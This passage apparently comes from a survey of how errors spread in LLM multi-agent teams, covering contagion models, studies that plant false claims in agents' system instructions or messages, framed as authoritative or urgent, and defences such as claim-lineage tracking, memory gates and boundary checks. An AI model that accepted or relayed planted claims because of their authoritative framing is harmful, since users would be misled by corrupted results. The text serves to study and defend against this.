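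Whether adoption of the claim grows depends on the topology. We can assign each agent a weight, then replace it with the total weight of the agents it reads. For some sets of weights, this multiplies every weight by the same factor, called an *eigenvalue* of *A*. The largest eigenvalue in absolute value is the *spectral radius*, ρ(*A*). When the agents' adoption levels are proportional to the weights for that eigenvalue, each round multiplies adoption by 1 − δ + βρ(*A*), so it grows if βρ(*A*) is greater than δ.

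In a two-way star of five agents, the right weights are 2 for the hub and 1 for each worker. The hub reads four workers, so its new weight is 4, and each worker reads only the hub, so its new weight is 2. All the weights have doubled, so ρ is 2. In a mesh of five, every agent has weight 1 and reads four others, so ρ is 4. A claim could therefore grow in the mesh at half the β it would need in the star, though β itself may differ between the two.

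But β differed between the star and the mesh. Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from 20 trials per topology, each with five agents and five rounds. The best fit for β was 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the mesh, so βρ was 1.34 in the star and 1.48 in the mesh. Although ρ was twice as large in the mesh, the growth term was only about 10% larger.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, show how the number of links between agents could affect the spread of an error. If every link carries a fixed amount of influence, adding links helps the error grow. If each sender has a fixed total amount of influence to divide among its readers, the number of links doesn't affect whether the error grows. In their small test, six copies of xAI's Grok 4.3 behaved more like the first case. About a third of the agents that read a false claim adopted it, whether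 the sender had two, four or five readers, so more readers meant more adopters. When the researchers let the claim spread further on 12 tasks, it reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two links, and 33% when each had four or five.

Cutting links to contain errors also leaves agents with fewer opinions to compare. Niu and colleagues calculate this tradeoff for 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time. If their opinions are independent, an agent must read at least 16 others for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. At the level of exposure they assume, an error grows in any network where agents read that many others if they adopt more than about 52% of the false claims they receive.

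Even when the growth factor is above the threshold of 1, most errors can die out by chance. In simulations of such a network with a growth factor of 1.2, the claim reached seven or more agents in only about 20% of runs.

### A chain that breaks the rule

Xie and colleagues' appendix describes their chain as five agents with links that only run forward. The first agent doesn't read from any other agent, so its weight becomes 0 when each agent's weight is replaced with the total of its sources' weights. The second agent's weight becomes 0 on the next pass, and after five passes all five weights are 0. The chain's ρ is therefore 0. Its fitted values were β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005, and since 0.92 × 0 is less than 0.005, the error shouldn't grow under the condition. But in the actual runs, 92% of the agents had the error by the last round.

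If the loan team, for example, works as a one-way chain with the same invented β and δ as before, average adoption rises from 0.33 to 0.47 and then 0.58, and peaks at about 0.69 in the fifth round before it begins to fall. The condition correctly predicts that the claim will die out, because the first agent eventually drops it and no other agent passes it back. But at a recovery rate of 0.005, the first agent would still have a 50% chance of holding the claim after 138 rounds, long after most pipelines have finished.

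Niu and colleagues state the missing requirement that the network be *irreducible*, meaning that every agent can influence every other through some sequence of links. A one-way chain doesn't meet this requirement because later agents can't influence earlier ones. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) also uses a spectral radius as the boundary between fading and spreading, so the same caution applies. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem in REPA by adding up the effects along each finite route. For the five-agent chain, this kind of calculation gives the claim a 72% chance of crossing all four links at the first attempt (0.92⁴ ≈ 0.72).

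Even where the condition applies, it only shows whether a team has a loop, such as two agents that read each other, given the fitted values. Any loop makes ρ at least 1. Since the fitted β was never below 0.37 and δ never above 0.025, every team with a loop meets the condition and no team without one does.

The fitted values may not apply to real errors. The curves fit the data closely, but each uses two adjustable numbers to fit four points. The planted item in these runs was a meaningless random codeword, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained the exact code. Agents had no reason to reject a codeword, so a recovery rate near zero doesn't show that they rarely correct false claims. Xie and colleagues describe their risk indicator as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor.

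### Full adoption in five frameworks

The main experiment used a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. The researchers put it in the system instructions of the agent that first received the team's work, then counted the agents that repeated or relied on it.

| Framework | Topology | Agents | Average final adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
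| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| Camel | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

The claim moved down the chains one agent at a time. In the stars, adoption jumped once the hub agent had the claim, and in the meshes it was almost immediate. The claim spread even in teams that included a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent.

The result is striking, but the teams are very small. In a mesh of three, full adoption requires only two agents to accept the claim, so the experiment can't show whether every agent in a team of twenty would also accept it.

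### Starting at the hub or at a worker

In CrewAI and LangGraph, the two frameworks where a central hub connects the workers, a false claim planted in the hub's instructions reached every agent. When Xie and colleagues planted it in a worker's instructions instead, the adoption rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. They conclude that the hub acts as a barrier between the workers.

The worker figures are too low for that explanation alone. In a team of four, a single agent adopting the claim already makes the rate 25%. Unless the rates are averages over the whole run, the worker itself must often have failed to adopt the claim. In LangGraph, for example, a worker acts only when the supervisor selects it, so a worker that was never selected couldn't have spread the claim. Part of the gap may therefore come from runs in which the worker never adopted the claim.

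The contagion model doesn't explain the gap either. In a four-agent star, its growth pattern gives the hub about 1.7 (√3) times the weight of a worker, but claims from the hub spread six to ten times as far. One likely reason is that β depends on direction. Workers receive the hub's messages as instructions, while the hub can question the reports they send back. This would also fit the small losses that Huang and colleagues found in hierarchical teams, where the faulty agent didn't make the final decision.

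An error can do serious harm without reaching many agents. *Sherlock* (2025) injected faults at every position in more than 100 generated workflows. Faults in the last step were the most likely to spoil the result, followed by those in the first step. Faults in the middle mattered least because later steps could often correct them. An error in the last step may reach no other agent, like the typing slip that made the loan team's writer report a breach. Designers should start with the hub to limit spread, but they should also check the last step if they want correct results.

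### Do early errors lock in?

Xie and colleagues argue that an error becomes harder to remove once other work depends on it, an effect they call *consensus inertia*. To measure this, they intervened at different steps in a software team's work and counted how many rounds of erroneous material had built up by then. The average was 1.0 round at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

These numbers show that more work needs fixing when a correction comes late, but not that a late correction is more likely to fail. An uncorrected error will affect more of the agents' work as time passes, even if they would drop it at the first objection. A better test would give teams the same correction at different steps and compare how many agents still relied on the claim afterward.

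The idea is still plausible. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that agents often made a new plan after running into a problem but kept the belief that had caused the problem. By step 6, a false claim may also have shaped the design, the code and the tests. These can agree with each other, and an agent that checks the correction against them will find that all three contradict it.

### Why the claim was so persuasive

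The claim also spread almost completely partly because the researchers put it in the system instructions. Developers train language models to follow these instructions, so an agent that accepts a claim from them is behaving as intended. The later agents then read output from an agent that treated the claim as settled.

In a second experiment, the researchers inserted claims as ordinary messages. The tasks covered data analysis, mathematics and school science, and the researchers ran 60 trials for each combination of framework, kind of task and presentation. They counted a trial as infected if the claim reached the final result.

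| How the message presented the claim | CrewAI | The other five frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 0% to 3% | 0% to 47% |
| As authoritative | 32% to 52% | 85% to 100% |
| As urgent | 33% to 47% | 77% to 100% |

The 47% for plain claims came from MetaGPT on mathematics, and every other combination was below 12%. Since the topologies were the same throughout, the way the claim was presented must account for most of the difference between the rows. The framework's code also matters, because CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star topology, but LangGraph was infected in 98% to 100% of the trials with authoritative or urgent claims.

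Ordinary mistakes probably fall between these extremes. They rarely have the authority of a system instruction, but unlike stray messages, they arrive in another agent's normal output, which the next agent relies on for facts. In Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline, most of the wrong figures survived without any special presentation. The 100% results are better evidence about mistakes in system prompts or an orchestrator's instructions, which agents receive as orders.

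An ordinary mistake can also gain authority as agents pass it on. Suppose a subagent writes that the borrower "probably" owes another 40 million, and the orchestrator tells the calculator to add 40 million to the liabilities. The calculator receives the guess as an instruction, with little to indicate that the figure needs checking.

### Tracking each claim

As a defence, Xie and colleagues built a program that checks every message between agents before delivery. It keeps a *lineage graph*, which records where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it. The program splits each message into single claims and compares each one with the claims it has already confirmed.

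The program lets a claim through if it follows from the confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts them, the program blocks the message and returns it to its author with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of failed rewrites, the program removes the contradicted claim so that the team can continue.

All other claims are uncertain, and the operator can choose one of three modes for handling them. The fastest mode passes them on with a warning and never treats them as confirmed. The balanced mode checks those from influential agents, such as a hub, against outside evidence. The strict mode checks every uncertain claim this way.

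For the first comparison, the program uses a small model that was right on only 71% of test claims. GPT-4o-mini was right on 79%, but it wrongly confirmed 20.5% of the unsupported claims, compared with 2.3% for the small model. The small model is the better choice for this job because an unnecessary "uncertain" leads to an extra check at most, while the program treats a wrongly confirmed claim as true from then on.

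The researchers tested the program on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. For comparison, they had agents review their own messages before sending them. The cost column is in *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write.

| Defence | Clean results, all claims | Clean results, authoritative or urgent claims | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 6% | 101 | 13,200 |
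| Tracking, fastest | 89% | 86% | 150 | 20,800 |
| Tracking, balanced | 93% | 90% | 179 | 30,900 |
| Tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 215 | 56,300 |

The overall rates include plain claims, which mostly fail even without a defence. The third column gives a fairer comparison by averaging the published results for authoritative and urgent claims alone. Tracking looks even better there next to self-review, which hardly protected against these claims. The strict mode used almost three times as many tokens as the fastest one but raised protection against these claims by only about 7 percentage points.

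Results were weakest on LangGraph. When authoritative claims entered its data-analysis tasks, the fastest mode kept only 20% of results clean, while the balanced and strict modes kept nearly all of them clean. For urgent claims in science questions, the fastest mode kept 82.5% clean, the balanced mode 52.5% and the strict mode 45%. Extra checking apparently made results worse there, possibly because each check is another chance to confirm a false claim by mistake.

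Blocking was essential. When the researchers kept detection but let contradicted claims through, only 3% of results were clean, compared with 2% without any defence. Singh and Pawar's end check had the same limitation. When the program did not split messages into single claims, it kept 40% of results clean.

A defence can also keep a result clean by stopping the agents from finishing the task. AGrail, a rival method that replaces suspicious messages with a placeholder, kept 75% to 83% of results clean, depending on the kind of task. But only 5% to 21% of its runs were safe completions, compared with 83% to 99% for the tracking program's three modes.

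*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes attaching a related record to each claim. Each agent must pass on the source, the level of support and the list of earlier stages unchanged, and a program checks that it did. The framework also compares every version with the original claim, not just the previous version, which could catch the gradual loss of caveats in the bank's retold note. However, a false claim can still pass these checks as long as no agent changes its label.

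Both methods need something reliable to compare claims with. If the bank first enters the borrower's accounts as confirmed claims, the tracking program can detect that 440 million contradicts them and return the figure to the gatherer. Otherwise, the program can only mark the figure as uncertain, and in the fastest mode it goes to the calculator with a warning that the calculator may ignore. Once someone finds the correct figure, they can still follow the record's links from the 440 million to the ratio and the verdict, and correct those too.

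## Five team designs compared on equal budgets

Planting a false claim shows how far it can spread, but not how much a team's own mistakes hurt its ordinary work. Kim and colleagues ran the same tasks with a single agent and with four kinds of team, without planting any faults. They released the study in December 2025 and extended it in 2026. Its best-known finding is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. The study's success rates show that these numbers can't be ratios of wrong answers.

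### The 260 configurations

Each configuration combines one model, one design and one benchmark. The nine main models came from OpenAI (GPT-5 nano to GPT-5), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5). The study tested all nine on four benchmarks but only eight on the other two, because Anthropic had withdrawn Sonnet 3.7 by then. With five designs, this makes 260 configurations, 180 on the first four benchmarks and 80 on the other two.

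The team designs were the independent, centralized (star), decentralized (mesh) and hybrid teams described at the start. Independent teams had three agents and an aggregator that joined their answers. Centralized teams had an orchestrator that directed three subagents for up to five rounds. In decentralized teams, three agents debated for three rounds. Every design used the same tools and task prompts.

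Kim and colleagues say they also matched the maximum number of iterations, by giving each team member fewer than a single agent. But the budgets were not equal in practice. The settings they list allow a single agent 10 iterations and a centralized team up to 45 (three subagents, three iterations each, five rounds). The teams also used more turns, as the table shows, and a single agent solved about three times as many tasks per token as a centralized team.

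| Design | Average turns | Tasks solved | Failure rate divided by a single agent's | Published amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The fourth column comes from the success rates. For independent teams, the calculation is

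(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.630 / 0.534 ≈ 1.18

Independent teams failed about 18% more often than a single agent, centralized teams about 1% more often, and decentralized teams slightly less often. Kim and colleagues report that the ratio of team failures to single-agent failures ranges from roughly 1.1 to 1.3, but only the independent design falls within that range.

These success rates appear to cover only the four benchmarks in the first version of the study, because the single agent's results on those four average exactly 46.6%. If the other two benchmarks are included, the ratios become about 1.14 for independent teams and 1.03 for centralized ones.

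### What the 17.2 measures

In the current version, 17.2 is a "trace-level" factor, the estimate of extra work from coordination failures mentioned at the start. Kim and colleagues don't give a formula for it.

Even with this definition, the number for independent agents is puzzling. They exchange no messages, the researchers counted no coordination failures among them, and they used only 58% more turns than a single agent. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures (12.4%) and used six times as many turns as a single agent, yet their factor is only 5.1.

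The first version of the study defined the factor as a team's error rate divided by a single agent's. The revision used that definition for a separate task-level factor, which ranges from 1.1 to 1.3, but kept the values 17.2 and 4.4 for the trace-level factor. This is probably why people still quote those two values as ratios of error rates.

In an independent team, an error can travel only from an agent to the aggregator, so there is little room for the cascade that the name "error amplification" also suggests.

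### An upper limit on amplification

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) derives a limit on how much a team can multiply failures. Suppose each of *n* agents does one part of a task and gets it wrong with probability *p*. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This probability can't be greater than *np*. Adding up the agents' individual chances of error gives *np*, which counts a run with two errors twice even though it is only one failed run. Dividing by the failure rate of one agent gives the limit:

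(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ) / *p* ≤ *n*

A team of three can therefore fail at most three times as often as one agent. In Banu's example, three agents each write part of a software change and get it wrong 10% of the time. The combined change fails 27.1% of the time, or 2.71 times as often as one agent's part. If a central reviewer catches half of the errors, the failure rate falls to about 14.3% and the ratio to 1.43. For a team of *n* agents, a reviewer that catches a share *d* of the errors lowers the limit to *n*(1 − *d*).

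The independent teams in the main experiment had three agents, and no design had more than four, counting the orchestrator. A ratio of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents. Correlated errors can't explain a ratio that high either, because *np* is still the upper limit. Agents that fail on the same tasks bring the ratio closer to 1.

The single agent's failure rate lowers the maximum possible ratio further. The agent failed on 53.4% of the tasks, so a team that failed on every task would have a ratio of only 1.87 (1 / 0.534). A ratio of 17.2 would require a team to fail on 918% of its tasks. The 4.4 for centralized teams also exceeds the maximum, so it can't be a ratio of failed tasks either.

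Even the assumption that any error spoils the result seems too pessimistic for these teams. Under that assumption, the ratio would have been about 1.68 if each of the three independent agents had failed as often as the single agent and their failures had been statistically independent. The actual ratio was 1.18, so probably the combined answer was often good enough when one agent was wrong, or the agents tended to fail on the same tasks.

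Banu uses the older definition of 17.2 and treats the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 as broadly consistent with his theorem, since a reviewer should reduce amplification. He warns against using the two numbers to estimate what share of errors an orchestrator catches. In his model, their ratio would imply about 74%, but the task-level results don't support a figure that high.

### Did error amplification predict performance?

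Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 260 configurations. It predicts the success rate from the model's general ability, the numbers of agents and tools, a single agent's success on the benchmark, and five measures of coordination, including the trace-level factor.

Error amplification had no significant effect of its own once the regression included the other measures (p = 0.658), and its effect did not depend significantly on the number of tools (p = 0.332). There was some evidence that its effect depended on how well a single agent did (p = 0.022), but with 19 effects in the regression, one result at that level could easily be due to chance. That result was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

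The researchers conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between designs better than error propagation does. But they define efficiency as the success rate divided by the relative number of turns. Independent teams, for example, scored 0.234 because they solved 37.0% of tasks with 1.58 times the turns. The regression therefore predicts success partly from success itself, which could hide an effect of errors.

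The values for error amplification range from 1.0 to 17.2, exactly the range of the averages for the five designs. This suggests that every configuration with the same design received the same value. If so, the regression can't separate error amplification from the other ways in which the designs differ, which is another reason not to treat the result as proof that cascades don't matter.

The coordination measures added little predictive power. A regression using only model ability, tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in success on held-out configurations, while the full version, with 20 parameters, explained 37.3%.

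The regression predicted the best design more reliably than it predicted success rates. It correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out configurations from the benchmarks it had been fitted to. But when the researchers tested three newer models on the web-research benchmark, it predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three, and each model did better with another design.

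### Fewer factual errors, but not more finished tasks

The study's counts of factual errors are better evidence of whether teams correct mistakes. The three designs in which agents can check each other's work (centralized, decentralized and hybrid) averaged 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent. This is a relative reduction, so an error rate of 20% would fall to about 15.5%. The largest reduction was 31.4%, on financial analysis, where numerical answers are easier to check. Independent teams had 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent.

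The table shows how often four kinds of error occurred.

| Error | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts itself or its premises | 12.3% to 18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Calculation drifts more than 5% from the truth | 20.9% to 24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaves out earlier information | 15.8% to 25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Misunderstanding or conflict between agents | None | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

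Cross-checking helped most with omissions, perhaps because an orchestrator that reads three reports can fill a gap in one with information from another. It helped less with calculations that drifted as rounding and unit errors built up over several steps, which is the closest thing here to an error cascade. Hybrid teams were worse than a single agent on these calculations, at 26.4%, even though they had both an orchestrator and direct links between subagents.

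The lower error rates did not lead to many more finished tasks. Decentralized teams solved 1.1 percentage points more of the tasks than a single agent, and centralized and hybrid teams solved slightly fewer. Some of the corrected errors may not have affected the outcome, and coordination may have used up turns the agents needed to finish their tasks.

Cross-checking may not account for all of the reduction either. The teams whose agents could check each other's work used about four to six times as many turns as the single agent, which might have corrected some of its own mistakes with that many turns. The experiments that planted a fault in one agent give better evidence about correction.

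### Why financial analysis gained and planning lost

Results differ widely between tasks, which the average success rates don't show. For two of the designs, the table gives each team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, calculated from the published results. A number below 1 means the team failed less often.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
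| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 1.92 | 1.66 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 0.99 | 1.10 |

The last two rows are less certain because each configuration ran only 20 tasks. Still, the ratios vary much more between benchmarks than between the two designs on any one benchmark. The results also depend on the model. In the web research test with newer models, an independent team did worse than a single agent when both used GPT-5.2 (35% compared with 45%) but slightly better when both used Gemini 3.0 Pro (40% compared with 36%).

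The study's largest gain was on the financial tasks, where centralized teams solved 63.1% and a single agent solved 34.9%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. In the traces, the single agent searched for news and company filings one after another and didn't get far with either. The team divided the research among its subagents, which could search at the same time and cover more material.

Better error correction can't account for most of the centralized teams' gain. Independent teams improved too, by 57%, even though their agents couldn't check each other's work and the aggregator didn't compare their answers. Their gain in percentage points was about 70% as large as the centralized teams'. The orchestrator catching mistakes could explain the rest, but so could a better division of the work or the extra turns.

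In PlanCraft, an agent has to craft an item from the materials it has, and each step depends on the one before. A single agent asked to make a diorite wall looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized team assigned one subagent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Everyone could already see the inventory and looking up the recipe took one step, so only the third subagent had much to do. The team used much of its budget on messages that the task hardly needed.

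Banu shows how dividing work this way can use more tokens even if no agent makes a mistake. In his example, a single agent fixes a bug in three steps of 100 tokens each. If three agents do one step each, each of the two handoffs takes 25 tokens to communicate and 20 for the next agent to work out what it missed. The total rises from 300 tokens to 390. A handoff can also lose information that the next agent needs, so some of PlanCraft's losses may well have come from errors passed between agents.

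But the independent teams had the biggest loss on PlanCraft, solving 17.0% of the tasks, 70.0% below the single agent's rate. Their agents couldn't pass errors to each other, but each had fewer iterations, and a plan that stops one step early fails even if every earlier step was correct.

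## A corrupted entry in shared memory or a working file

Shared state, such as a common memory or a spreadsheet, can help agents recover what a message left out, as MetaGPT's message pool did. But an error stored there can last longer than an error in a message and reach more agents.

The design goes back to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s. Each of its programs handled one part of the problem, such as recognizing words or predicting the next phrase. The programs posted their guesses on a shared data structure, the *blackboard*, and reacted to what was already there instead of calling each other. Each guess had a credibility rating and links to the guesses that supported it, which a shared spreadsheet lacks unless its designers add them.

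### How a stored error differs from a message

Suppose the gatherer again misreads the borrower's liabilities as 440 million, but this time types the figure into a shared spreadsheet. The figure stays there after the gatherer finishes its job and shuts down. A month later, an agent on another team opens the spreadsheet for a report on the whole industry. This agent now relies on the gatherer's mistake, even though the gatherer would never have sent it a message. It sees only "440", with no sign of who entered the number, when, or from which row of the accounts.

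Information's *provenance* is the record of where it came from. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) call the loss of this record "provenance collapse" in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. When an agent's error is stored, it also becomes shared input for every later reader. In Yu and colleagues' tests, errors in shared input did much more harm than local errors.

The entry can be a setting rather than a fact. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets a shared date tool to put the year first. Another agent later uses the tool, expecting the month first, and its analysis goes wrong, but the log shows only a successful call to the tool.

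### Corrupted attachments in a shared workspace

In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) studied how a bad entry affects a whole run by building a team of agents that communicate only through shared memory. A coordinator reads the memory and chooses which specialist works next. The specialists include agents for tables, documents, images, audio, calculation and fact-checking. Each reads the entries it needs and writes its result back, and a final agent combines the results into an answer.

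The researchers took 32 tasks with attached files from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, and ran each with clean and corrupted inputs, keeping the prompts, tools and random seeds the same. They mostly corrupted the text or table that a program had extracted from a file, because extraction errors are more common than damaged files. They swapped columns, changed numbers, removed sections, blurred images and added background noise to recordings. This gave 614 pairs of runs across three models (GPT-5-mini, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B).

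To compare two runs, they reduced each to a sequence of events, such as which agent the coordinator chose and whether a tool call succeeded. They then counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other:

distance = number of edits / length of the longer sequence

If the clean run has three events and the corrupted run has the same three plus six more, the distance is 6/9, or about 0.67. The measure doesn't depend on the wording of messages, so a run with a wrong number in every message can still have a distance of 0.

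| | Same answer as the clean run | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Same path** | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| **Different path** | 40.3% | 39.9% |

The corruption changed the answer in 55.2% of runs, and in more than a quarter of those, the path through agents and tools showed no sign of the corruption. In one such run, a watermark on an image did not change which agents and tools were used, but the final answer omitted several fractions from a list.

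Symbols inserted into the number cells of a spreadsheet had the opposite effect. The run grew from three steps to nine as agents repeated calculations and checked facts, but it ended with the same answer. But when an audio transcription failed, the run usually stopped early. In the 4.5% of runs where nothing changed, the agents had ignored the corruption or it hadn't mattered to the task.

These examples suggest that agents react when corruption breaks a tool or produces obvious nonsense, and carry on when the content still looks plausible. But agents may react to a type of corruption in one case and carry on in another. Watermarks are also among the five corruptions that raised GPT-5-mini's token use the most.

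| Corruption | Median tokens, relative to the clean run | Same answer as the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong text encoding | 2.4 | 23.3% |
| Watermark on an image | 2.1 | 7.0% |
| Blacked-out text | 1.9 | 17.8% |
| Reduced image contrast | 1.8 | 9.3% |
| Misread characters in scanned text | 1.4 | 21.7% |

Mazhar and colleagues call a run "recovered" if it reached the clean run's answer by a different path, even if that answer was wrong. Only 16.3% of runs that used more than twice the clean run's tokens gave a correct answer, as did only 23.8% of runs that used less than 1.2 times the clean run's tokens. Many recovered runs had therefore probably returned to a wrong answer.

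Some of the paths might also have changed without any corruption. When the researchers repeated clean runs of 20 tasks, most pairs of runs were identical or nearly identical, but the reported spread implies that about a quarter differed by 0.12 or more.

The silent errors are still a serious problem for monitoring. Many agent frameworks check for failed tools, repeated attempts and high costs. These checks would have missed the runs in which only the answer changed, because those runs had the same median cost as the clean runs. The checks might instead have stopped some of the 40.3% of runs that took a detour but still reached the original answer.

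### Contamination that surfaces at a later stage

Wang measured how far contamination travels through a pipeline of a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator, all running on GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. Wang planted false facts, preferences or instructions only at the planner. These could affect later agents only through a message, a tool result or the shared list of tools, so the results don't isolate the effect of storage. Of the 300 runs, 100 had no checks and 100 used each of two kinds of check at every boundary.

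| Stage | Contaminated runs, no checks |
|---|---|
| Planner | 40 of 100 |
| Executor | 47 of 100 |
| Specialist | 72 of 100 |
| Validator | 75 of 100 |

Wang describes this as a 1.9-fold amplification (75 / 40). But the contamination appeared in at least one agent's output in 78 runs, so in 38 of them it passed through a planner whose output looked clean. A preference for Python, for example, might not show in a plan but will show once a later agent has to recommend a programming language. The increase may therefore come from contamination that was present from the start and became visible later. Inspecting the planner's output would have missed about half of the runs that ended badly.

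With checks at each boundary, contamination reached the last stage in 0% of runs for one method and 4% for the other. The 0% method compared outputs with reference outputs from before the contamination, which a deployed system rarely has, so Wang calls it an upper bound. The 4% method checked for anomalies and adjusted its thresholds automatically. The 100 runs per condition were 20 repetitions of five scenarios, so both results are less certain than they would be with 100 different scenarios.

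A more practical check is to have a fresh copy of the model review an answer without seeing the contaminated conversation. In a separate test of eight models, this reduced contamination by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. Asking a model to review its answer within the same conversation was unreliable. It made no difference for GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4's contamination rate rose from 70% to 80%, though this was a difference of only two runs in 20.

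### Checking facts before they enter memory

Keeping a false fact out of memory is easier than finding everything that later used it. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) asks a model five times to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source supports a new fact, and stores the fact only if the average rating is at least 0.7.

The main test used 200 short synthetic texts, each with five true facts and five false ones, so a memory that stored everything was half false. Answers from that memory had an average F1 score of 0.474, where 1 means the answer matches the reference. With the gate, only 1.2% of stored facts were false and the score rose to 0.840. Rejecting facts at random lowered the score slightly, to 0.443, so the improvement didn't come from a smaller memory.

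Zhang and Li describe the harm as a cascade that grows over time. In their test, however, false facts made up 50% of the ungated memory for all 100 turns. The experimenters added these facts at a steady rate, so the test shows that stored errors damage answers, but not that stored errors produce new ones.

The gate worked much less well on real conversations with planted errors, where it cut the false share from 50% to 34.1% on one set and to 36.7% on the other. We can work out from the published rates what the gate did with each kind of fact.

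| Conversations | True facts stored | False facts stored |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo (long, with many sessions) | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| MSC (shorter, about personal details) | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 |

On the shorter conversations, the gate let through more than half of the false facts. On the longer ones, it rejected 42% of the true facts, even though the researchers had already put those facts in memory. Answers barely changed on either set, but this is weak evidence about the gate because the correct facts were available regardless of what it let through.

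Even a perfect gate of this kind tests only whether a fact matches its source, so it would pass a figure that was already wrong in the extract it checks against.

### A file that passes through many edits

An agent can also damage a store while doing legitimate work on it. In Laban and colleagues' round-trip test, models edited a document and then undid the edit. Each edit ran in a new session, where the model received the current files and an instruction but not the original version. If an earlier edit had changed a recipe quantity from 200 g to 800 g, the next model had nothing to compare it with.

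The benchmark covers 52 kinds of document, including recipes, accounting ledgers, subtitles and crystal structures, with six sets of files for most of them. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each kind. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, so it treats 200 g and 0.2 kg as equal but penalizes a change to 800 g.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
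|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

The scores are out of 100, and two edits make one round trip. GPT 5.4 finished at 71.5 after ten round trips. If it had lost the same proportion in every round trip as in the first, it would have finished at about 56 (0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56). The damage therefore accumulates more slowly over time, perhaps because less remains for a difficult edit to damage when it is repeated. But it continued in a longer test, where GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7 after 100 edits.

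Most round trips did little harm, but a few lost 10 points or more, and these accounted for more than 80% of the total damage. At least one such failure occurred in 38% of Gemini's runs, 50% of Opus's and 55% of GPT 5.4's. A check after each edit could therefore prevent most of the loss if it caught the large failures. Counting the entries before and after would catch deletions, which were the main problem with weaker models. Stronger models more often kept an entry but changed its content, which a count can't detect.

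Giving the models file tools and the ability to run code didn't help. GPT 5.4 finished at 68.3 with them and 71.5 without. But the tools were basic, and the researchers had left out tasks that a short program could do alone. On Python files, 17 of the 19 models finished with almost no damage. Newer models probably do better overall, since GPT 4o scored 14.7 and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5.

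### Two agents saving the same file

A shared file can end up wrong even if no agent makes a mistake. Suppose two agents are checking the loan borrower's figures, which are in millions, and each saves the whole file when it finishes.

| Time | Event | Assets in the file | Liabilities in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent A opens the file | 500 | 400 |
| 10:01 | Agent B opens the file | 500 | 400 |
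| 10:04 | A finds 10 million of unrecorded debt and saves | 500 | 410 |
| 10:05 | The calculator reads the file | 500 | 410 |
| 10:06 | B finds that a building is overvalued by 10 million and saves | 490 | 400 |

B's copy dates from 10:01, so saving it erases A's correction. Database engineers call this a *lost update*. The file now gives equity of 90 million and a ratio of 4.4 (400 / 90). The calculator has a *stale read*, a value that has changed since the calculator read it, and reports a ratio of 4.6 (410 / 90). Both ratios are within the loan limit of 5, but with both corrections the ratio is 5.1 (410 / 80) and the borrower is in breach.

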